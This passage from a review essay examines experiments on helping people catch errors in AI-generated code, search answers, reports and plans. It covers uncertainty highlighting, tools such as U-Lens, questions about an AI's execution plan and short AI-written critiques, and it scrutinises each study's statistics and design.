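All these experiments used short programs. *AI agents*, which carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each line, can now change several files at once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, of whom 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 38% reported relying on automated tests to review agents' code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-generated code than about human-written code.

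This makes a guide to the riskiest lines more attractive, but reviewers may prefer a guide that narrows their search. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools with developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One gave them an AI review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. The developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues' results suggest, however, that starting with an AI review may lead reviewers to overlook what the AI missed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of such effects, and of which evidence about an AI's changes helps reviewers.

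In a large change, highlighting also determines which lines get any attention. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines with ten faults, and a tool marks 100 lines that contain six of them. A reviewer who reads only the marked lines can find at most six faults, by reading a tenth of the code. Finding all six would be better than skimming all 1,000 lines in the same time and finding three, unless the four unmarked faults are the serious ones.

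## Highlighting doubtful passages in search answers and reports

Few people check every statement in a search answer or a report. Highlights can show them where to start, but they still have to look up each marked statement or ask the AI about it again. Coloured numbers made people check more in an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, but coloured words did not in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

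### One wrong figure about a car

In the first of two experiments, Spatharioti and colleagues asked 90 US crowd workers to imagine running a delivery service and choose between two cars. Each worker made five such choices. Every choice had a right answer, which was the car with more cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) for its length. Some workers used an ordinary search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The others used a search tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and gave no links.

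GPT-3.5 was mostly reliable on the first four pairs. The fifth pair always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give that car's cargo space with the seats up. This made the roomier car look smaller.

| | Ordinary search | Language-model search |
|---|---|---|
| First four choices: correct | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Fifth choice: correct | 93% | 47% |
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
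| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rating of the search experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People who used the language model took about half as long and liked the experience much more, but their accuracy on the fifth choice was 46 percentage points lower. This gap understates their overreliance. Of the 51 people with the tool, 27 received a wrong answer about the last pair, and all of them chose the wrong car. The other 24 chose correctly because the model had given them correct answers.

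Whether people got a right answer depended largely on how they worded the question. Among those who asked once, most who got a wrong answer had pasted the question from the instructions, while most who got a right one had rephrased it. Both groups in the experiment rated their results about equally reliable, so people misled by the model probably did not notice.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

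In the second experiment, 120 crowd workers each made three choices. They all used GPT-3 because the newer GPT-3.5 did not give access to its generation probabilities. One group saw plain text, and another saw every measurement with a probability of 50% or less in red. A third group also saw the remaining measurements in green. For a figure such as 47.2, the program used only the probability of "47". *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), the later version of the paper, reports that schemes with more than two colours had worked less well.

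The model usually gave correct figures for the first two pairs and a wrong one for the third. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain text.

| | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third choice: correct | 26% | 53%* | 58%* |
| Third choice: number of queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6* |
| First two choices: number of queries | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Rating of reliability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
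| Rating of the search experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Colour at least doubled accuracy on the third choice, mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the second choice, where the answer was right, 5 of 24 with colours and 2 of 19 without did so. The colours prompted checks mostly where they were needed, although about half of the people who saw them on the third choice still didn't check.

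Both groups with colours took significantly longer on the third choice. The red-only group made 0.8 more queries on average and was right 27 percentage points more often, or about three extra queries for each wrong choice prevented. The group with green marks was also slower on the first two choices, where there was little to find. Ratings were slightly lower with colours, but these differences could be due to chance. People who saw colours complained more often that the tool gave no sources.

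The design made the colours unusually useful. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements in a hidden instruction for every query except the first one about the last pair. The error therefore usually appeared in red, and anyone who asked again would normally get the right figure. In ordinary use, a second answer may repeat the mistake. The tool in these experiments was set to give the same answer to the same input, and a user could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

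People in the medical experiment had no such help. Red words appeared throughout their answers, many of them irrelevant to the question, and people had to read sources to check them. This may explain why colours helped in one experiment and not in the other. Even in the car experiment, 53% to 58% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two cars. In its design library, Microsoft presents the coloured numbers as an example for designers in *Uncertainty highlighting*, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with a system's actual users.

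### Marking errors and omissions in a report

Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlights in work that took hours. In the study, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024), business researchers at Accenture had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT drafts along with the prompts, and could use any sources and as much of the drafts as they liked.

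The highlights had three colours. Purple text matched the prompt and information in databases or public sources, so it was probably correct. Orange text was possibly untrue. Blue text below the draft listed points from the prompt that the draft had left out. An omission leaves no words to highlight, and a separate list is one way to show it, but this works only if something specifies what the text should contain.

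| | No highlights | Orange and blue | Orange, blue and purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | not significant | 61% |

The group without highlights also missed more factual errors than the groups with them, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. If these are relative differences, highlights reduced missed errors by about 24% and 9%. The effect may have shrunk because people paid less attention to the colours the second time, or because the second summary contained different errors.

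Adding purple greatly increased the time taken but did not help people detect omissions. The green numbers in the car experiment show a similar pattern, so marking text that is probably correct seems not to be worth the extra time. It is less clear how much time using only orange and blue adds, because when people work at very different speeds, a difference can be substantial even if it is not statistically significant.

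Errors that people missed had a good chance of reaching the final version. The finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's drafts, according to text-comparison software.

Participants did not report learning much, and all three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they were more aware of the types of errors to look for. Renée Richardson Gosline, the MIT researcher who led the collaboration, told Stackpole in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that people were not more likely to say the highlights had made them more accurate, which she takes as a sign of overconfidence. But a highlight can help someone find an error without teaching them about types of errors, so the similar answers could also be accurate. Participants' trust in language models and willingness to use them did not change significantly.

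Accenture developed the tool and employed the participants, and the author note for Gosline, Zhang and colleagues lists four of the seven authors as Accenture staff. The article does not report the sample size, the number of factual errors in the drafts or the share of errors each group missed. "31% more" could therefore mean missing 80% of the errors instead of 61%, or 30% instead of 23%. The figure of 140 participants comes from Chakraborty (2024), *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, a column by one of the Accenture authors in Fortune, a magazine that Accenture sponsors.

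### What the colours meant

In the car experiment, numbers were red if the model had given them a low probability, while orange passages in the reports were ones where a comparison with other information had found a possible error. As with code, marking text by low probability can miss errors that the model is confident about. A comparison with sources can catch such errors, but only if the sources cover the point and are correct.

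Both experiments mainly show how people respond to fairly accurate highlights, as the experiment with the edit model's highlights did for code. They don't show how well an automatic tool would find errors, because Spatharioti and colleagues arranged for the wrong figures to have low probabilities, and the MIT and Accenture researchers placed their highlights using both software and human judgement.

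### Hits, misses and false alarms

A mark on a wrong statement is a *hit*, a mark on a correct statement is a *false alarm*, and a wrong statement without a mark is a *miss*. The number of each determines how much a reader gains from checking the marked text.

Suppose a report has 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and a reader without highlights notices three of the ten. Two tools each mark 12 statements. The reader spends two minutes checking each marked statement and recognises every error among them. The last two columns show how many errors remain if the reader still notices 30% of the unmarked errors, and if the reader skips the unmarked text.

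| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Checking time per hit | Errors left, rest read as before | Errors left, rest skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | – | – | – | 7 | – |
| Accurate tool | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 min | 1.4 | 2 |
| Inaccurate tool | 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 min | 4.9 | 7 |

A reader who relies entirely on the inaccurate tool spends 24 minutes checking and leaves as many errors as a reader with no highlights.

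False alarms become a bigger problem as the AI improves. If only one statement in 100 were wrong and the accurate tool kept the same rates, it would mark an average of 0.8 wrong statements and 4.4 correct ones per report. Only about 15% of its marks would be on wrong statements, compared with 67% before, and readers would have good reason to ignore them.

The total number of errors caught can also hide harm. A reader who checks only what the accurate tool marks catches eight errors instead of three, but no longer catches any unmarked errors. This reader will do much worse if the tool misses more errors in ordinary use than it did in the test.

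To test whether highlights draw attention away from the rest of the text, researchers have to leave some errors unmarked and compare how often people with and without highlights find them. The comparison is necessary because the unmarked errors may be harder to spot than the marked ones. The MIT and Accenture researchers planted unmarked errors in their drafts, but the article reports no separate result for them, so it is unknown whether the highlights had this effect.

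### Helping readers act on a mark

Even when a highlight marks the right passage, the reader must still work out what might be wrong and how to check it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that helps with both. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who used language models daily. Each participant read three long answers by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, about a person, an event and a scientific topic, and highlighted whatever seemed doubtful while thinking aloud.

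Readers doubted anything from a single date to a whole passage, and sometimes the relation between two statements. One reader noticed that an answer first described something as observed in 1054, then gave 1968 as the year of its first detection. Either sentence might look fine alone, so colouring individual words could miss the contradiction.

People were suspicious of exact names and numbers, and also of vague explanations. They preferred to look up precise facts on the web and to ask the model about unclear passages. They didn't pursue some doubts when the point was unimportant or hard to check. Several wanted the tool to show the most doubtful parts first and leave the details for later.

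U-Lens boxes doubtful passages in the answer and ranks them in a list beside it. When the reader selects one, a card explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it. U-Lens ranks words, sentences and longer passages by the probability that the facts don't support them, which a statistical model estimates using signals from text generation. Mei and colleagues trained and tested this model on 7,059 examples from 150 AI answers, keeping the examples from 30 of the answers for testing. GPT-5.4 had labelled the examples with the help of web searches. U-Lens ranks possible contradictions by a language model's confidence that it has found one.

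Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 then tested the tool by preparing AI answers for a teammate. They had only five checks per answer, so they had to choose what to verify. Each person used U-Lens for one answer and a simpler interface for another. The simpler one used the same statistical model to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
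|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct statements (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13* |
| Checks that reached the right verdict | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3* |
| Quality of the note for the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59* |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94* |

With U-Lens, people checked far fewer false alarms, finished sooner and found the task less demanding. They may also have judged the statements more accurately, but the difference in correct verdicts could be due to chance.

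The averages suggest that people recognised roughly 3.5 errors with U-Lens and between 1.4 and 3.1 with sentence labels. With U-Lens, they correctly judged about 3.6 statements in five checks, and almost all of those statements were wrong. With sentence labels, they correctly judged about 3.1 statements, but some of those may have been free of errors. These figures are uncertain, partly because the reported averages for checks fit 16 participants rather than 18.

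The high accuracy of U-Lens's marks may not carry over to other models. Mei and colleagues chose answers with a moderate number of errors, and on a more accurate model's answers the tool would raise more false alarms for each error it caught. GPT-5.4 labelled the examples used to train the tool and also helped identify the errors in the test answers, so the tool's marks may have matched those errors more closely than they would match an independent fact-checker's findings. Because both interfaces marked doubtful text, the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without marks.

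Participants still decided for themselves how to check, using the main recommended method in 43 of 90 checks. Thirteen of the 18 said U-Lens had pointed out details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But eight found the explanations repetitive or thought they contained too much information.

Six participants worried that the marks interrupted their reading or weakened their understanding of the whole answer. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, looked harder for problems outside the boxes. Mei and colleagues report how many checks people made on false alarms but not how many unmarked errors they missed, so their results don't show which reaction had the larger effect.

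## Asking questions about an AI's plan before its draft is accepted

Highlights mark words in a finished text, but an AI system can also go wrong earlier, by choosing a bad approach. Many systems now show a *plan*, a list of proposed steps, along with the resulting draft. A plan can reveal errors that are hard to see in the draft, such as omissions. If a summary leaves out the decisions someone has to act on, a reader may notice that no step in the plan mentions them. This only works if people examine the plan, and they can accept a plausible plan as quickly as a plausible draft.

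In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help. In July and August 2025, they had 214 adults in the UK and the US review plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Any error in a plan carried over into its draft.

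| Task | Seeded error |
|---|---|
| Announce three improvements at a library (warm-up) | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | A wrong step: emphasise what users praise |
| Argue for importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summarise a council meeting for the mayor | A missing step: list the follow-up actions |
| Summarise an article for the Anne Frank House about new research on her death | Irrelevant steps: sort the article into themes, and stress her resilience and her diary's symbolism |

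For each task, participants rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. They then completed the step for their group, rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted a response as accurate if it identified the seeded error or, for a sound draft, did not claim an error.

### One faulty step, four ways to review it

In the product-review task, the participant plays a researcher telling a design team what users think of a note-taking app. Many reviewers complain that notes don't sync between devices or that recurring reminders disappear. But step 5 of the six-step plan is to emphasise the positives, so the draft describes a largely positive experience and calls the problems minor. Checking the draft sentence by sentence might not reveal this bias, because a one-sided report can consist entirely of genuine quotations.

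| Group | What participants did before giving feedback |
|---|---|
| Control (60 people) | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions (45) | Opened at least one step and said what it assumed, by ticking suggested answers or writing their own |
| What-if (50) | Picked the most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both (59) | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

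The two questions target different skills in the psychologist Diane Halpern's account of critical thinking. Naming assumptions is part of analysing an argument, while imagining a changed step is a way of testing a hypothesis.

The questions also differ in how much they reveal about the plan's flaws. For step 5, one suggested answer was "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important", and the other said that a balanced view is more persuasive. Reading the two together gives a strong hint that the plan is one-sided. In the council task, a suggested answer for the last step was that action items are not the focus for executives, which names what the plan left out. The what-if question had the same wording in every task and gave no such hints. If the assumptions group did better, the hints may be part of the reason. People had to open the right step to see them,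 but on average they opened more than the one step required.

GPT-4o helped write the suggested answers, and one refers to a 300-word limit that the product-review task doesn't have. A system that automatically generates such questions gives the user more AI text that could be wrong.

The what-if question directs people to the step they consider most important, but a faulty step may not look important. Few people would choose a superfluous step about a diary's symbolism, for example, and they can't choose a step that is missing from the plan.

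### No clear advantage over a "Proceed" button

Participants accepted flawed drafts least often with the assumptions question and most often with the what-if question. This difference was significant (χ² = 10.25, p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Ghosh and colleagues show the overreliance rates only in a chart, but their effect size, Cramér's V = 0.19, gives an idea of the gap. For two groups of similar size,

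V ≈ d / (2√(m(1 − m)))

where d is the difference between the two rates and m is their average. If m is anywhere between 30% and 70%, d is about 17 to 19 percentage points.

However, neither question differed significantly from the control, a "Proceed" button. The test only shows that people did better with the assumptions question than with the what-if question, which had a higher overreliance rate than the button. The abstract nevertheless calls the assumptions question the most effective at reducing overreliance. A designer deciding whether to add a question at all needs the comparison with the button, which was inconclusive.

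Underreliance was highest in the control group and lowest with the assumptions question, but the differences were again not significant. These figures show no sign that the question made people reject sound drafts. The question led people to change their readiness rating more often than the button did (p = 0.03), but this counts changes in either direction, whether or not they were improvements.

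Even the difference between the two questions is less certain than its p-value suggests. The reported V and χ² are consistent with a test that treats all 285 judgements as independent, but the 95 people in the two groups made three judgements each. Someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss the next, so three judgements from one person provide less information than three from different people. A common adjustment divides χ² by 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. If ρ is above about 0.24, the difference is not significant after this adjustment and the correction for multiple comparisons.

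Required answers did reduce overreliance in the writing experiment by Tao and colleagues, where students had to give a reason for every decision, including decisions on flawed suggestions. In the plan experiment, a participant could answer a question about a sound step without ever looking at the faulty one.

### A statistical model with the opposite result

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which accounts for each person making several judgements. It compares the odds of accurate feedback, meaning the chance of accurate feedback divided by the chance of inaccurate feedback. With the assumptions question, the odds were 0.45 times those in the control group (p = 0.002). Taken literally, this means the question made people considerably worse at judging the drafts.

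The paper's appendix gives the model's estimate of accuracy for each group. The last column below subtracts each estimate from 100%.

| Group | Rank by accuracy in the raw results | Accuracy in the model | Accuracy if the model's outcome was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The model's ranking is the exact reverse of the raw ranking. Adjusting for the tasks can't explain this, because everyone did all five. The model also adjusts for traits such as Need for Cognition, but that would rarely reverse a whole ranking. The task results conflict in the same way, since people were less accurate on flawed drafts than on sound ones in the raw results but more accurate on flawed drafts in the model.

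All of this could be explained if the model's outcome was inaccurate feedback, mislabelled as accurate. This would also fit a statement in the appendix that the assumptions question made people less likely to judge incorrectly. But the appendix defines the outcome as a correct judgement and doesn't mention any reversal, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the odds of accurate feedback were about 2.2 times those in the control group, and the question did outperform the "Proceed" button.

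The appendix also gives inconsistent p-values for the assumptions group against the control. The value is 0.002 before a Tukey adjustment for multiple comparisons and 0.33 after it, but the adjustment should raise it only to about 0.01. Without the data or a correction from the researchers, the model can't be used as evidence that the question helps or does harm.

### Could the people who left have changed the result?

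The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started out almost equal. They ended with 60, 45, 50 and 59 people, which the researchers describe as minor differences due to dropout. If each group started with 60 people, a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out. The share could be higher, because the paper doesn't report how many people started.

The dropout matters if the people who left would have reviewed the drafts differently. Suppose the 45 who finished accepted 40% of the flawed drafts, and the 15 who left were impatient and would have accepted 70%. The rate for all 60 would have been 47.5%, so the dropout makes the question look 7.5 points better than it is. If careful people left because they found the task tedious, the bias goes the other way.

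The question itself may not have made people drop out, since the group that answered both questions lost almost nobody compared with the control. But the people who finished may still have differed between groups. Their Need for Cognition scores differed with borderline significance (p = 0.05), and people who enjoy effortful thinking may find more errors with any interface. Comparing everyone who started, including the judgements they made before leaving, would show whether the result depends on who stayed.

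### Noticing an error without correcting it

Participants wrote feedback on the drafts, but neither they nor the AI then revised them. The experiment therefore measures whether people noticed errors, not whether the errors were corrected. If the AI did revise the drafts, someone who wrote that the app report ignores complaints might get back a version with one token complaint added. Someone else might miss the faulty step but ask for more quotations about syncing, and so get a better report.

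The scoring also depends on the list of seeded errors. According to the draft in the council task, Councilmember Richardson introduced the motion and it passed unanimously, but the transcript doesn't establish either claim. Under the rule described in the paper, a participant who caught only these claims would be counted as missing the error, even though a false statement about a vote could embarrass the mayor more than a missing list of actions. The supposedly sound essay on drug imports also has a flaw. It cites a study by naming the computer file that lists it, which a reviewer could reasonably object to in a paper for a health ministry.

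The paper does not report how long the groups took, so the time the questions add is unknown. Workload did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.39). Participants found the assumptions question less demanding than the two questions together (p = 0.01), but not significantly less demanding than the what-if question.

### Helpful questions and detected errors

According to the abstract, users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, even though it was less effective. The detailed results don't support the claim about helpfulness, because the two questions' ratings did not differ significantly. Only the group with both questions gave significantly higher ratings than the assumptions group (p = 0.0001) and the what-if group (p = 0.01).

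People rated two questions as more helpful than one for giving feedback on the plan and draft, but having both did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group. Two questions may well give people more to write about without leading them to the error. In the meal experiment, the evidence for a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it was also weaker than later accounts suggest.

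Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people, who tried both questions and the button on the product-review and drug-import tasks. They tended to prefer the assumptions question.

| | Assumptions | What-if | "Proceed" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked most | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Best for reviewing the AI's response critically | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Least useful | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Would keep for everyday work | 5 | 3 | 2 |

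Two further people wanted to keep both questions for everyday work.

The interviews show that a question can change what people look at. Before answering the questions, only four of the 12 participants read the plan first, and five concentrated on the draft. The questions sent people back to steps they had skipped and to the source documents. One participant had skimmed the app report without knowing how to begin checking it. The assumptions question led them to a step where the AI seemed to rely on information that the source file didn't contain. Another participant said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

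These accounts don't establish which question catches more errors. Participants repeated the same two tasks with each design, so they had already seen the faulty plan by the second round. Several treated the what-if question as a prompt to double-check the plan's logic, instead of imagining a different outcome as intended. The experiment also compared just two particular questions, one of which came with suggested answers, so the paper's conclusion that analysing arguments works better than testing hypotheses goes further than the evidence.

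### Short critiques attached to suggestions

An interface can also show users ready-made objections. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested *provocations*, which are one- or two-sentence critiques that a language model writes of its own suggestions. Unlike the questions about plans, provocations don't require an answer. An earlier paper on a prototype of this kind, *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), left open when such critiques should appear and what form they should take.

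Twenty-four experienced spreadsheet users shortlisted either charities to receive a grant for work with children or bad films for a family evening. The system suggested criteria for ranking the candidates, which participants could change, apply or ignore. Half of the participants also saw a critique under each criterion. For example, the critique of the suggestion to favour larger grants was that these "may not always mean more impact on children".

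| | With critiques | Without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of charity shortlists (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of film shortlists (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Actions in the interface | 155 | 152 |
| Self-rated reflection when working with AI (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| Trust in the system | 5.29 | 5.04 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With 12 people per group, the study had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect. Drosos and colleagues base their argument mainly on what people said while working. For example, one participant realised that box office figures measure a film's popularity more than its quality.

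The study did not count errors, and the researchers told participants that there was no correct shortlist. More varied shortlists could mean that people thought for themselves, but they could also include more bad choices. One questionnaire item suggests a risk, because people who saw critiques agreed less that they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong (an average of 3.08 against 4.08 out of 5, p = 0.039). With so many items, one such result could easily be chance, but people may also have assumed that the critiques made their own checking unnecessary.

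The charity task contained something close to a countable error. The AI suggested ranking charities by past performance, but the spreadsheet had no data on it, and the critique included this objection. A follow-up study could count how many people apply that criterion with and without the critique. It could also include critiques with objections to sound criteria and count how many good suggestions people then drop. Repeating the task over several weeks would test whether people start to ignore the critiques, since one participant was already "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it".
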